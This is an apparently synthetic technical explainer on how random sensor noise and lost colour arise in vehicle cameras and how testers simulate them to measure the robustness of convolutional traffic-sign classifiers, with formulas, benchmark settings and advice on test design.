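# How random noise and missing colour affect convolutional image classifiers in vehicles

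## How does a camera image reach the classifier, and where do noise and lost colour arise?

A convolutional neural network (CNN) is a computer program that learns from labelled examples to sort images into classes. Vehicles use CNNs to recognise features such as lane markings, pedestrians and traffic signs in camera images. In poor light, the pixel values in these images fluctuate at random, which engineers call noise. A fault or a deliberate design choice can also remove some or all of the colour. Researchers study both problems by taking an unmodified image from a dataset (the clean image), adding noise or removing colour to produce a corrupted image, and checking whether the network still classifies it correctly.

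Traffic sign classification is a convenient running example because the task is narrow, every image has one correct answer, and sign designers rely on colour along with shape, icons and text.

### The image and the network

A computer represents a colour image as an array of height × width × 3 numbers. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, usually a whole number from 0 to 255. Programs often divide these values by 255 so that they lie between 0 and 1. A 48 × 48 pixel image of a sign therefore contains 6,912 numbers.

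A CNN turns that block into an answer layer by layer. The first layer holds small filters, which are grids of weights. Each filter slides across the image, and at every position the network multiplies the weights by the pixel values beneath them and adds up the results:

$$z_{i,j} = b + \sum_{c}\sum_{u,v} w_{c,u,v}\; x_{c,\,i+u,\,j+v}$$

Here $x$ is the pixel value in colour channel $c$, $w$ the filter's weight and $b$ a constant. The sums form a new map, with high values wherever the image resembles the filter's pattern, such as an edge between red and white. Training determines these patterns by adjusting the weights until the network makes few mistakes on its examples. Pooling shrinks each map by keeping only the largest value in every small block, and later layers apply their own filters to the maps of earlier ones. The last layer produces one score per class, and the network's answer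 is the class with the highest score.

*Man vs. Computer* (Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues, 2012) describes a network of this kind that the Swiss research institute IDSIA built to classify traffic signs. The network takes a 48 × 48 colour image and applies a hundred filters of 7 × 7 pixels, producing a hundred maps of 42 × 42, which pooling reduces to 21 × 21. After two more rounds of filtering and pooling, 250 maps of 3 × 3 remain. These feed a layer of 300 units, which produces 43 scores, one for each type of sign. A first-layer filter that spans all three colour channels computes a weighted sum of 7 × 7 × 3 = 147 pixel values. Noise on any of these values enters the sum directly, and if one colour channel is blank, a third of the terms are zero.

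### The German benchmark

The 43 sign types belong to the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), which Stallkamp and colleagues compiled for a competition in 2011. They recorded about ten hours of daytime video on German roads in March, October and November 2010, at 25 frames a second. As a car approaches a sign, the sign appears in many successive frames, small and coarse at first, then larger and often blurred. All the frames of one physical sign make up a track. Stallkamp and colleagues dropped tracks with fewer than 30 images and sign types with fewer than nine tracks. From each longer track they took 30 evenly spaced images, so that signs on slow roads would not be overrepresented. That left 51,840 images of just over 1,700 signs, and 12,630 of these images form the test set. The split between training and test data keeps every track whole, because images from the same track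 look so alike that a network trained on some of them could easily classify the others.

In the 2011 competition, a committee of IDSIA's networks correctly named 99.46% of the test images, compared with 98.84% for the average human participant and 99.22% for the best. More than 15% of the committee's errors were on one diamond-shaped right-of-way sign with a yellow centre. The committee failed on about half of that sign's images, the ones so overexposed that the yellow had mostly gone. Humans generally have no trouble with this sign because its shape is unique. Overexposure also flattens contrast, so these errors don't show that lost colour alone was the cause. A CNN by Pierre Sermanet and Yann LeCun that discarded colour before training still reached 98.31%.

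A "clean" GTSRB image here is one that nobody has altered since the dataset was released. It still contains whatever noise the camera produced in daylight. The dataset includes no night driving, when camera images are noisiest.

### From light to numbers

*RGB Cameras Failures and Their Effects in Autonomous Driving Applications* (Ceccarelli and Secci, 2022) divides a vehicle camera into five components: the lens, the camera body, the Bayer filter, the image sensor and the image signal processor (ISP). The lens gathers light, and the body protects the electronics. Random noise and most colour loss come from the other three.

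The sensor is a silicon chip with a grid of millions of tiny light receivers, called photosites. Each photosite measures how much light hits it, but not the light's colour. The Bayer filter, a mosaic of red, green and blue filters over the sensor, lets only one of these colours through to each photosite. Every 2 × 2 cell has two green filters, one red and one blue. Green gets two because human eyes are most sensitive to it, according to *Impact of Power Supply Noise on Image Sensor Performance in Automotive Applications* (Gilroy, 2016), a master's dissertation carried out with the camera maker Valeo. Each pixel therefore starts with one measured value out of three. In a step called colour interpolation or demosaicing, the ISP estimates the other two from neighbouring photosites, for instance by averaging the nearest red readings. Two thirds of the numbers in a colour image are thus estimates.

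Noise enters the signal before any electronics process it, because photons arrive at random. If a photosite collects $\mu$ photons on average during an exposure, the actual count follows a Poisson distribution with standard deviation $\sqrt{\mu}$. Gilroy derives from this the best signal-to-noise ratio any camera can achieve, $\mu/\sqrt{\mu} = \sqrt{\mu}$. The standard deviation is 1% of the signal at 10,000 photons and 10% at 100. This random variation is called shot noise, and even a perfect sensor would have it (*Physics-based Noise Modeling for Extreme Low-light Photography*, 2021). Only collecting more light reduces it relative to the signal, which requires a longer exposure, larger photosites or a filter that blocks less light.

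Heat is a second source. Warm silicon releases electrons by itself, and according to *High-level numerical simulations of noise in CCD and CMOS photosensors* (2014) these discharge a pixel just as a photon would. Engineers call the effect dark current, since it flows with the lens cap on. *Physics-Guided Rectified Flow for Low-light RAW Image Enhancement* (2025) gives its size as

$$S = Q\,T^{3/2}\,C\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{E_{gap}}{2kT}\right)$$

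where $Q$ is the pixel's area, $T$ the absolute temperature, $C$ a constant of the particular sensor, $E_{gap}$ the energy needed to free an electron and $k$ Boltzmann's constant. With silicon's value of 1.1 electronvolts for $E_{gap}$, warming a sensor from 27 °C to 57 °C multiplies the dark current by about eight. The electrons appear at random, so this current carries its own Poisson scatter, and longer exposures collect more of it.

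During readout, transistors reset each photosite, amplify its signal and pass it to a converter that rounds it to a whole number. Each of these operations adds some error. Gilroy gives the rounding error as the converter's step size divided by $\sqrt{12}$, so a converter with finer steps reduces it. The basic model in EMVA 1288, a standard for measuring cameras, includes only photon noise, dark noise and rounding noise. According to *Der Standard EMVA 1288 zur Charakterisierung von Kameras und Bildsensoren*, dark noise in this model covers all noise from transporting and amplifying charge, wherever in the circuit it arises.

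That model omits the row noise that Gilroy studied. A car's supply voltage is not perfectly steady, and most modern sensors read all the pixels of a row at once, one row after another. A ripple in the voltage therefore shifts the pixel values of a whole row together, which produces horizontal bands in the picture. Gilroy found the bands most visible in low light, and he warns that disturbances from surrounding circuitry can outweigh the noise inside the chip. The noise that researchers most often add to test images has an independent random value for every pixel, so it does not resemble row noise and only loosely matches shot noise, which grows with brightness.

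The ISP is the last stage before the classifier. Besides filling in colour, it reduces noise, sharpens edges and compresses the result. If the noise reduction fails or stops halfway, the classifier receives the sensor's noise almost unchanged, though slightly smeared because colour interpolation has mixed each photosite's error into its neighbours. Even an ISP that works properly may not suit a network. *A Learnable Color Correction Matrix for RAW Reconstruction* (Liu, Mu and Xu, 2024) says that driving software usually takes the processed image as its input, and *Impact of ISP Tuning on Object Detection* (2023) notes that engineers generally tune ISPs for human viewers, often by personal taste. In one example in *ILLRAW* (2026), a paper that proposes detecting objects in raw sensor data, the camera's own processed image had the better colours and sharper edges, yet the detector missed most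 of the small objects in it, including traffic lights. A single picture chosen by researchers proposing a rival method is weak evidence, but it does show that an image can look good to people and still work poorly for a network.

### Where colour goes missing

A damaged Bayer filter is the most direct cause of lost colour. Photosites without their filters record only brightness, but the ISP still treats their readings as red, green or blue, so colours come out wrong or disappear. If colour interpolation fails instead, the image keeps the raw mosaic, in which each pixel holds a single colour value. The image looks coarse, and it has a green tint because half the photosites sit behind green filters.

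Many tests simulate a third fault, in which one whole colour channel drops out, as if the line carrying the red values had failed. This fault is easy to imagine and program, but it is unclear how a real vehicle camera would lose exactly one channel. Ceccarelli and Secci examined the camera component by component, and their list of failures does not include the loss of a single channel.

Colour can also be lost when every component is working properly. A photosite that receives more light than it can register outputs its maximum value. *Detecting traffic lights with RCCB sensors* (2022), by the camera test equipment maker Imatest, mentions an image in which red and yellow traffic lights were indistinguishable because the red channel had saturated, either in the sensor or in later processing.

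That image came from a camera designed to record less than full colour. Every colour filter blocks some light, and at night a car may need the light more than the colour. *ISS Image Pipe for Alternate CFA Formats* (Mangla, Hua and Dabral, 2017), a Texas Instruments report for engineers who program the company's vehicle chips, describes layouts that replace some of the coloured filters with clear ones.

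| Layout | Red | Green | Blue | Clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayer | 25% | 50% | 25% | none |
| RCCB | 25% | none | 25% | 50% |
| RCCC | 25% | none | none | 75% |
| Monochrome | none | none | none | 100% |

An RCCC camera records only brightness and red. Mangla and colleagues consider that enough for software that only has to find traffic signals, and they suggest monochrome cameras for jobs such as watching the driver. RCCB keeps enough colour to produce a picture that people can look at, after strong correction. *Cross-spectral Gated-RGB Stereo Depth Estimation* (2024) reports that RCCB improves night-time performance by about 30%, and Imatest reports that carmakers use RCCB widely.

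High-sensitivity filter layouts separate colours less well. *Non-RGB color filter options and traffic signal detection capabilities* (2022) reports that some of them make yellow signals hard to tell from red ones, and proposes shifting the edge of the red filter as a remedy. *The GYYCy Color Filter Array* (Singh, Singh and Singh, 2026) reports that lane markers are affected too. It notes that all the high-sensitivity layouts for cars keep the red filter because red lights and signs are important. It argues that this is a mistake, because a camera could compute red more accurately as the difference between yellow and green, and gain sensitivity as well. Reducing noise therefore often means losing some colour information, and a classifier behind an RCCC camera never receives a full-colour image.

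Some products seem to ignore colour when recognising road signs, as opposed to traffic lights. *bAdvertisement* (2022), a study of attacks on driver-assistance systems, projected signs in front of a car fitted with a commercial camera, the Mobileye 630 PRO. The camera accepted all of them as real, including those in colours that no real sign uses.

### A list of what can fail

In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), a method from reliability engineering, analysts go through a product part by part and ask how each part could fail, why, and with what effect. They then rank the failures by risk, which combines probability and severity, and deal with the worst first. Ceccarelli and Secci applied FMEA to a vehicle's front camera and checked the results against earlier literature. They identified 26 failures, including rain, ice, dead pixels and a broken lens, and listed the component, input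 and output for each. "No Bayer Filter" is a failure of the filter in which light goes in and raw data with wrong colours come out. "No Noise Reduction" is a failure of the ISP in which raw data go in and an image comes out with the noise still in it. In both cases the camera keeps sending images, so the failure is harder for the vehicle to notice than if the images stopped.

The derivation links both corruptions to physical causes but does not establish how often they occur. Ceccarelli and Secci could not assign credible risk ratings to the individual failures "due to the absence of reference data", so they omitted the ranking step of the analysis. They dismiss a couple of failures as very rare, such as the bright lines that a laser scanner can burn into a sensor, but offer no estimate for a lost Bayer filter or failed noise reduction. Instead, they fed altered images to object detectors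 and to a simulated self-driving car to gauge how bad a failure would be. A risk rating also requires the likelihood of failure, which would have to come from fleet records or repair statistics.

An FMEA also considers failures one at a time, but a real camera can have several at once. *Analysis of Automotive Camera Sensor Noise Factors and Impact on Object Detection* classifies 30 "noise factors", a term it uses for much more than random pixel values, and tests two of them, obstruction and windscreen distortion, singly and together. The loss in detection performance from both together was not simply the sum of the separate losses. The combined effect of noise and weak colour on a classifier may likewise differ from the sum of their separate effects.

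### Random corruption and deliberate attack

The effects of photons, heat and worn parts described so far don't depend on which pixels matter to the classifier. *Robustness testing of AI systems* (2021), a case study on GTSRB, uses several types of random noise, each to model a departure from ideal conditions when the camera captures or processes an image. An adversarial perturbation, by contrast, is computed by an attacker, often from the network's weights, to cause a wrong answer while changing the image as little as possible.

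A simple calculation shows how much more a deliberate change to an image can affect a classifier than random noise of the same size. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of $d$ pixel values and all the weights have the same magnitude $a$. Independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ on every value mostly cancels out, so it moves the score by about $\sigma a \sqrt{d}$. If an attacker instead shifts every value by $\sigma$ in the harmful direction, the effects add up and the score moves by $\sigma a d$. For a 48 × 48 colour image, $d$ = 6,912, so the attack moves the score about 83 times as far as the noise does. Real networks are not weighted sums, so the figure is only an illustration, but it explains why a classifier can tolerate visible grain and still be fooled by a change that no human would notice. Ceccarelli and Secci similarly note that a pixel that has died by accident will probably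 do no harm, but that altering a single pixel chosen by an attacker may be enough to change the classifier's answer.

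## How are noise and missing colour reproduced in test images?

Most testers take clean images from a dataset and alter the pixel values with a few lines of code, rather than using broken cameras. Papers often describe the change only as "Gaussian noise" or "greyscale", but programmers implement each in several ways, which give the network different pixel values.

In the formulas below, $x$ is the clean value of one colour channel of one pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\tilde{x}$ is the corrupted value. The function clip replaces values below 0 with 0 and values above 1 with 1.

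### Four noise formulas

Gaussian noise adds a random number from a bell-shaped normal distribution with mean zero:

$$\tilde{x} = \operatorname{clip}(x + \varepsilon), \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

The noise level σ is the same across the image, but the program draws a new $\varepsilon$ for every channel of every pixel, so a plain grey surface comes out covered in coloured specks. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduces ImageNet-C, a standard set of corrupted test images, and links this type of noise to low light.

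Shot noise imitates the counting of photons:

$$\tilde{x} = \operatorname{clip}(k/c), \qquad k \sim \operatorname{Poisson}(c\,x)$$

The scale $c$ is the average photon count of a fully white pixel, so a smaller $c$ means stronger noise. At $c$ = 60, a mid-grey value of 0.5 corresponds to an average of 30 photons with a standard deviation of √30, a signal-to-noise ratio of about 5.5. A dark value of 0.05 corresponds to an average of 3 photons, and its ratio is only √3, or about 1.7. In absolute terms, the dark pixel fluctuates less, by about 7 grey levels out of 255 compared with 23 for the mid-grey one. A black pixel does not fluctuate, because an average of zero photons always gives a count of zero. *ConwayNet* (Cohen and Gilmore, 2026), a study of a network design meant to resist noise, points out that even extreme shot noise therefore leaves a black background clean and the object on it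 recognisable.

Impulse noise overwrites some values completely:

$$\tilde{x} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{with probability } p/2 \\ 1 & \text{with probability } p/2 \\ x & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Bit errors can cause impulse noise, according to Hendrycks and Dietterich. The program replaces each colour channel of a pixel independently with probability $p$, so an affected pixel usually takes on a strong colour and only rarely becomes pure black or white. The share of affected pixels is also larger than $p$. At $p$ = 0.27, the program replaces at least one channel in 1 − 0.73³ = 61% of the pixels.

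Speckle noise multiplies the random number by the brightness of the pixel:

$$\tilde{x} = \operatorname{clip}(x + x\,\varepsilon), \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

For a pixel of brightness $x$, speckle noise has a standard deviation of $\sigma x$ and shot noise has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{x/c}$. If a surface becomes four times as bright, its shot noise doubles and its speckle noise quadruples.

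ImageNet-C has five severity levels for each corruption. The Python library yamle, which adapts the original code, has these settings for images at least 65 pixels wide:

| Level | Gaussian σ | σ in grey levels (of 255) | Shot scale $c$ | Impulse share $p$ | Speckle σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 20 | 60 | 3% | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 31 | 25 | 6% | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 46 | 12 | 9% | 0.35 |
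| 4 | 0.26 | 66 | 5 | 17% | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 97 | 3 | 27% | 0.60 |

At level 5 of shot noise, a value can only be 0, ⅓, ⅔ or 1, so the image also loses nearly all its intermediate tones.

The amount of noise at each level depends on the image size. For images of 32 pixels or less, the same code uses Gaussian noise levels from 0.04 to 0.10, and for 64-pixel images from 0.04 to 0.18. "Level 5" can therefore mean 26, 46 or 97 grey levels. For sizes from 33 to 63 pixels, which include 48 × 48 traffic sign images, the code in yamle stops with an error. Testing a sign classifier on these images therefore requires enlarging them or using the settings for another size. If a paper reports only the level, readers cannot tell how much noise was added.

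Noise levels can also be compared by measuring how much the image changed. Cohen and Gilmore computed the mean absolute change per pixel and found that the shot noise in MNIST-C, a set of corrupted handwritten digits, matches level 5 of the table, while its impulse noise matches level 4. Noise settings can also be confusing because some software takes the variance σ² instead of σ. A variance of 0.01 means σ = 0.1, or 26 grey levels, whereas a σ of 0.01 is less than 3 grey levels, which most people would not notice.

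### Clipping and rounding

Before clipping, Gaussian noise leaves the average brightness of an area unchanged. Clipping alters that near black and white. On a black pixel, half of the random numbers are negative and become 0, while the positive half stays. The average is then

$$E[\max(0,\varepsilon)] = \int_0^\infty \frac{t}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\, e^{-t^2/2\sigma^2}\,dt = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 0.4\,\sigma$$

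At level 5, clipping raises the average value of a black pixel to about 0.15, or 39 grey levels, and lowers white by the same amount, which reduces the average difference between them by 30%. Strong Gaussian noise therefore also reduces contrast, so one can't attribute all of a classifier's errors at that level to graininess. Clipping also reduces the standard deviation of the noise on a black pixel to 0.58σ. Even at mid-grey, nearly one value in five is clipped to 0 or 1 at level 5.

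Cohen and Gilmore also use a corruption that needs no clipping. They blend the image with uniform random values $u$ between 0 and 1:

$$\tilde{x} = (1-t)\,x + t\,u$$

Here the loss of contrast is at least explicit, because the factor $1-t$ scales down every difference in the original image.

To store the result, a program multiplies the pixel values by 255 and converts them to whole numbers. Cohen and Gilmore round down, $\lfloor 255\tilde{x} \rfloor / 255$, which darkens the image by half a grey level on average, a negligible amount next to noise of 20 grey levels or more. The file format can have a larger effect. Hendrycks and Dietterich saved ImageNet-C as lightly compressed JPEG files, and they acknowledge that its images with Gaussian noise also have slight compression damage.

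### Five ways to remove colour

Greyscale conversion replaces the red, green and blue values by one weighted sum, which the program copies into all three channels because the network still needs three inputs:

$$Y = 0.299\,R + 0.587\,G + 0.114\,B$$

The weights come from the television standard ITU-R BT.601 and roughly follow the sensitivity of the human eye. A red sign with pixel values (200, 30, 40) becomes 59.8 + 17.6 + 4.6 = 82, and a blue one with (30, 80, 170) becomes 9.0 + 47.0 + 19.4 = 75. Most drivers would never confuse the two colours, but their grey values differ by only 7 levels, about a third of the standard deviation of level 1 Gaussian noise. A plain average of the three channels would give 90 for the red and 93 for the blue, so which sign looks darker depends on the weights.

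Channel zeroing sets one colour channel to zero, for example $\tilde{R} = 0$, and leaves the other two unchanged. The resulting image is darker overall but still has colour. White turns cyan, and a red sign turns nearly black. A network may do badly on such an image because it lacks the information from the red channel, or because its training images had no cyan backgrounds.

Filling the channel with its mean, $\tilde{R} = \bar{R}$, removes the same information without darkening the image as much. The tester can use the mean of that image or of the whole training set. Using the image's own mean leaves its average red value unchanged.

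Copying one channel into all three, $\tilde{R} = \tilde{G} = \tilde{B} = R$, gives a true black-and-white picture, like a photograph taken through a red filter. The choice of channel strongly affects the contrast within a sign. A red rim with a value of 200 in the red channel is hard to distinguish from a white background of 255, but the same rim has a value of 40 in the blue channel and stands out sharply.

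Skipping colour interpolation keeps only the value that the Bayer filter would have let through at each position:

$$\tilde{x}_{c,i,j} = m_{c,i,j}\; x_{c,i,j}$$

The mask $m$ is 1 where the filter over position $(i,j)$ has colour $c$, and 0 elsewhere, so two thirds of the numbers become zero. Red and blue keep a quarter of their value and green keeps half, averaged over a 2 × 2 cell. The table shows how each operation changes the two example colours and white.

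| Operation | Red sign (200, 30, 40) | Blue sign (30, 80, 170) | White (255, 255, 255) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale conversion | 82, 82, 82 | 75, 75, 75 | 255, 255, 255 |
| Red channel zeroed | 0, 30, 40 | 0, 80, 170 | 0, 255, 255 |
| Red channel filled with a mean of 124 | 124, 30, 40 | 124, 80, 170 | 124, 255, 255 |
| Red channel copied into all three | 200, 200, 200 | 30, 30, 30 | 255, 255, 255 |
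| Interpolation skipped, average per cell | 50, 15, 10 | 8, 40, 43 | 64, 128, 64 |

A mosaic made from a finished image only approximates a real one, because the camera has already interpolated, sharpened and compressed the values that the mask picks out. Shrinking the mosaic changes it further, and averaging neighbouring pixels would blend it into a smooth, dark picture with a green tint. In *Tolerate Failures of the Visual Camera With Robust Image Classifiers*, Atif, Ceccarelli and colleagues (2023) resized images when they simulated this failure on traffic signs, so their test images may be smoother than a real mosaic.

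### The order of operations

Networks rarely receive pixel values between 0 and 1 directly. Most programs first normalise each channel by subtracting a mean $\mu$ and dividing by a standard deviation $s$, both computed from the training images:

$$z = \frac{x - \mu}{s}$$

Networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, commonly use $\mu$ = 0.485 and $s$ = 0.229 for red. If a tester zeroes the red channel before normalisation, the network receives (0 − 0.485)/0.229 ≈ −2.1 at every position, the value for no red light. If the tester zeroes it afterwards, the network receives 0, the value for average red, which is about 124 of 255. The phrase "we set the red channel to zero" in a paper can therefore describe either the second or the third row of the table above.

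Setting the red channel to zero after normalisation removes a third of the terms from a first-layer filter's sum. If the channel is set to zero before normalisation, its values become −2.1, and the red terms add −2.1 times the sum of the filter's red weights at every position. This shifts the filter's whole output map up or down.

Adding noise after normalisation causes the same problem. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.08 then corresponds to only 0.08 × 0.229 = 0.018 on the original scale for the red channel, which is less than 5 grey levels instead of 20.

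Tests that combine both corruptions need yet another decision. If the program adds noise and then converts to greyscale, the weighted sum averages three independent errors and the noise level falls to

$$\sigma\sqrt{0.299^2 + 0.587^2 + 0.114^2} \approx 0.67\,\sigma$$

with identical grain in all three channels. In the opposite order, the noise keeps its full strength and puts coloured specks on an otherwise colourless picture. A monochrome camera could never produce such an image.

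### How camera noise differs from the formulas

The formulas above apply to finished images, but a camera's noise arises before the ISP has done its work. Mohammadi, Honari and colleagues (2026), in *Why Low-Light Cameras Go Color Blind*, describe the raw sensor image $D$ as the clean signal $I$ plus four kinds of noise:

$$D = I + N_{\text{shot}} + N_{\text{read}} + N_{\text{band}} + N_q$$

Shot noise follows a Poisson distribution whose strength depends on the gain $K$, the number of digital units per electron. Read noise is Gaussian and comes from the circuits. Banding noise is also Gaussian, but all the pixels in a row share the same random value. The last term is the rounding error, which is uniform between −$q$/2 and +$q$/2 for a step size $q$. Since the four are independent, their variances add up:

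$$\operatorname{Var}(D) = K I + \sigma_{\text{read}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{row}}^2 + \frac{q^2}{12}$$

The shot noise corruption keeps only the first term of this model, with $K = 1/c$, and the Gaussian corruption keeps only the second. A real sensor always has both. The first term dominates in bright areas and the others dominate in dark areas, where cameras perform worst, so the standard shot noise corruption is least realistic there. Speckle noise has the same weakness because it leaves black pixels unchanged, but Atif and colleagues used it at several strengths to represent failed noise reduction.

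In very low light, even the assumption that noise averages out to zero fails. A camera subtracts a black level, the value its sensor gives without any light, and this value drifts with temperature and exposure time. Mohammadi and colleagues model the error as one random offset shared by the whole image. Brightening a night image multiplies its values by 100 to 200, so an offset of 0.05% of the full range can grow to 10%. The effect is strongest in dark areas, which often turn purple. The researchers trained noise-removal networks on increasingly detailed noise models. Adding row noise and rounding error improved the results, and adding the black-level error removed much of the false colour, but not all. Noise and wrong colours at night can therefore come from the same sensor and appear together, but testers usually simulate them separately.

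The ISP changes the noise further. According to *Task-Aware Image Signal Processor for Advanced Visual Perception* (2025), a typical ISP first replaces defective pixels, using their neighbours or a median, and later applies gamma encoding. Impulse noise is therefore a poor model of a few dead photosites when the ISP is working. It is a somewhat better model of data errors that occur between the ISP and the classifier.

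Gamma encoding is a curve that brightens dark tones for display, and it changes how noise depends on brightness. The curve is close to a square root, $v = \sqrt{L}$, where $L$ is the amount of light as a fraction of white. A small error $\delta$ in $L$ becomes an error of about $\delta/(2\sqrt{L})$ in $v$. If white corresponds to $N$ photons, shot noise in $L$ has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{L/N}$, so in the encoded image it becomes

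$$\frac{1}{2\sqrt{L}}\sqrt{\frac{L}{N}} = \frac{1}{2\sqrt{N}}$$

After encoding, shot noise no longer depends on brightness, while read noise, which is constant in $L$, becomes stronger as the image gets darker. This calculation ignores noise reduction and the details of real tone curves, but it suggests that a finished picture should have the most noise in its shadows. The shot noise corruption is applied to values that a camera has already encoded, so it puts the most noise on the brightest areas. In this respect, plain Gaussian noise may be closer to a finished photograph, although it is a cruder model of the physics.

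### Noise that neighbouring pixels share

All four corruption formulas treat each pixel separately, but real noise in finished colour images comes in small blotches because neighbouring pixels share part of their error. *TM-BSN* (Park, Oh and Cho, 2026) attributes this shared error to colour interpolation and finds that the correlation forms a diamond around each pixel.

A simple interpolation method shows why. Suppose a photosite behind a red filter gets its green value as the average of its four green neighbours, each with independent noise of standard deviation σ. The average has a standard deviation of only σ/2, and its covariance with any one of the four neighbours is σ²/4. The correlation is therefore

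$$\frac{\sigma^2/4}{\sigma \cdot \sigma/2} = 0.5$$

With independent noise it would be 0. Better interpolation methods also mix the colours. *Towards Realistic Low-Light Image Enhancement via ISP Driven Data Modeling* (2025) uses one that draws on neighbouring values from other channels, so an error in a green reading can also affect the red and blue values.

Other researchers point to different causes of correlated noise. *Towards a General-Purpose Zero-Shot Synthetic Low-Light Image and Video Pipeline* (2025) says that compression is often responsible. *CARD* (2025) reports correlation in the sensor noise itself, particularly in sensors that read one row after another. The researchers estimated how the noise varies together across neighbourhoods of 64 pixels, using images from an industrial camera with its lens cap on. These explanations are compatible, because the sensor, the interpolation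 and the compression act one after another on the same image.

Correlation matters in a test because averaging reduces blotchy, correlated noise less than independent noise with the same σ. Shrinking an image by a factor of four in each direction averages blocks of 16 pixels, which cuts independent noise to a quarter of its level, for instance from 20 grey levels to 5. So a tester who adds independent noise to a large camera image and then shrinks it to the network's input size runs a much milder test than one who adds the noise after shrinking. For this reason, Pais, Faccio and colleagues (2026), in *Making the Discrete Continuous*, cut their raw images into slices instead of shrinking them.

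### Simulations that start from raw data

Recent work tries to add noise to the raw data, where it arises. *DarkQA* (2025), a benchmark of dark indoor scenes for models that answer questions about images, reverses the ISP's steps to estimate the raw data behind a finished picture. It then adds shot, read, pattern and rounding noise at levels that depend on the severity, and runs the ISP forwards again. Each image also has an equally dark version without added noise, so a tester can separate the effects of noise and darkness. Ordinary noise corruptions don't allow this comparison because they don't change the brightness of the scene.

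The right noise settings depend on the camera. *SNIC* (2025) measured them separately for each colour channel and each ISO setting, the camera's control for amplification. For Sony sensors, a combination of Poisson and Gaussian noise was accurate enough, and adding noise from real dark images brought no measurable improvement. For other cameras, the researchers did use dark images. *Physics-Guided Rectified Flow for Low-light RAW Image Enhancement* uses separate noise settings for each pixel, on the grounds that one variance for the whole sensor misses differences between pixels that matter in low light.

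A neural network can also learn to generate noise from pairs of clean and noisy photographs. *sRGB Real Noise Modeling via Noise-Aware Sampling with Normalizing Flows* (2026) compares real photographs with the output of several such generators, measuring how strongly the noise in a pixel correlates with the noise around it. The paper's own generator came closest to the real pattern. A noise-removal network trained on its output scored 0.39 decibels better than one trained on noise from the best earlier generator. The paper still treats training on real noisy photographs as the upper limit.

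Pais and colleagues tested whether a vision model responds to simulated noise as it does to real noise. They took raw images of people in good light, converted the pixel values to electron counts and reduced the light so that the noise changed with it. They also made a naive version by scaling every pixel down evenly. Then they ran a person detector on both versions and on real low-light images with people of similar size. The physically based version always gave scores closer to those on the real images, and on several measures only that version was statistically indistinguishable from them. On the strictest measures, which require the detector to outline a person very precisely, both versions gave scores that differed from those on the real images. The researchers suspect that less accurate labels in the real dark images may explain part of this difference. The images came from a Sony consumer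 camera, so a vehicle camera would need its own check.

The same dataset gives a rough sense of how harsh the standard levels are. After slicing, the test images contain 9,650 labelled views of 4,690 people, many in traffic scenes and some in low light. In fewer than 100 of these views, the area around the person averages less than 100 electrons per pixel. At level 1 of the shot noise corruption, even a white pixel receives only 60 photons. Judged by light alone, the mildest standard level is darker than about 99% of these views. The comparison is rough because noise reduction and shrinking would remove much of the noise from a real image before a classifier received it. Still, it suggests that level 5, with 3 photons for white, is far outside ordinary driving conditions.

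### A sensor without its colour filter

Simulations of lost colour have had less attention. Ceccarelli and Secci simulate a missing Bayer filter with the BT.601 greyscale weights, and Atif and colleagues also use greyscale conversion. A real sensor without its filter would record something else. The signal behind a filter of colour $c$ is

$$n_c = \int L(\lambda)\, q(\lambda)\, T_c(\lambda)\, d\lambda$$

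where $L$ is the light arriving at wavelength $\lambda$, $q$ the sensitivity of the silicon and $T_c$ the share of light that the filter lets through. Without the filter, $T_c$ is 1 at every wavelength, and the photosite adds up all the light that silicon can detect. That includes near-infrared light unless another filter in the camera blocks it. Greyscale conversion instead combines three filtered signals with weights chosen for human eyes. Two signs that look equally bright in a greyscale image could differ clearly on the bare sensor, or the other way round.

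The bare photosites also collect more light, so shot noise would be smaller relative to the signal and bright areas would saturate sooner. The ISP's colour correction would produce false colours. For example, if the ISP normally doubles the red signal and multiplies the blue by 1.5 to make white surfaces look white, three equal readings of 80 would become (160, 80, 120), giving the whole image a magenta tint. Atif and colleagues mention that the failure may alter colours as well as remove them, but they simulate only the colourless case.

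## How is a sensitivity test set up and scored?

A sensitivity test compares a classifier's predictions on clean images with its predictions on corrupted copies of the same images. The tester chooses which corruptions to include, how strong to make them and how to score the predictions. Each choice can change which of two networks looks better.

### The procedure

A tester should start from a claim that the test could refute, such as "On 48 × 48 pixel images of German signs, accuracy falls by at most 3 percentage points under Gaussian noise up to σ = 0.08, added after resizing." This claim specifies the images, the corruption and its range, the score and the threshold, whereas "The classifier is robust to noise" is too vague to test. ISO/IEC 24029-3, a draft standard on the robustness of neural networks (International Organization for Standardization [ISO], 2025), requires developers to specify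 the disturbances and justify their choice of threshold before the assessment. Otherwise they could set the threshold just above the measured drop. The draft sets no universal threshold, because a tolerable drop depends on the task. By June 2026, ISO had registered the final draft for formal approval.

The corruptions should represent the ways the camera can fail and the conditions in which the vehicle will drive. Ceccarelli and Secci turned their list of 26 failures into 130 test configurations. They merged failures that look alike in the image, such as dirt on the lens and dust on the sensor. They left out failures that produce no image or have no single definite effect, and a few they considered very rare. Of the 130 configurations, 36 simulate dirt and 25 simulate blur, but only ten simulate noise and one simulates a missing Bayer filter. A plain average over all 130 would depend mostly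 on how many variants of each failure the researchers had programmed, so they report results by failure.

*A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) criticises standard test sets for grouping corruptions by benchmark design instead of by how an image forms. A failure analysis avoids that problem, but analysts can only list failures they think of. The ISO draft therefore also describes deriving new categories of disturbance from failures recorded in the field.

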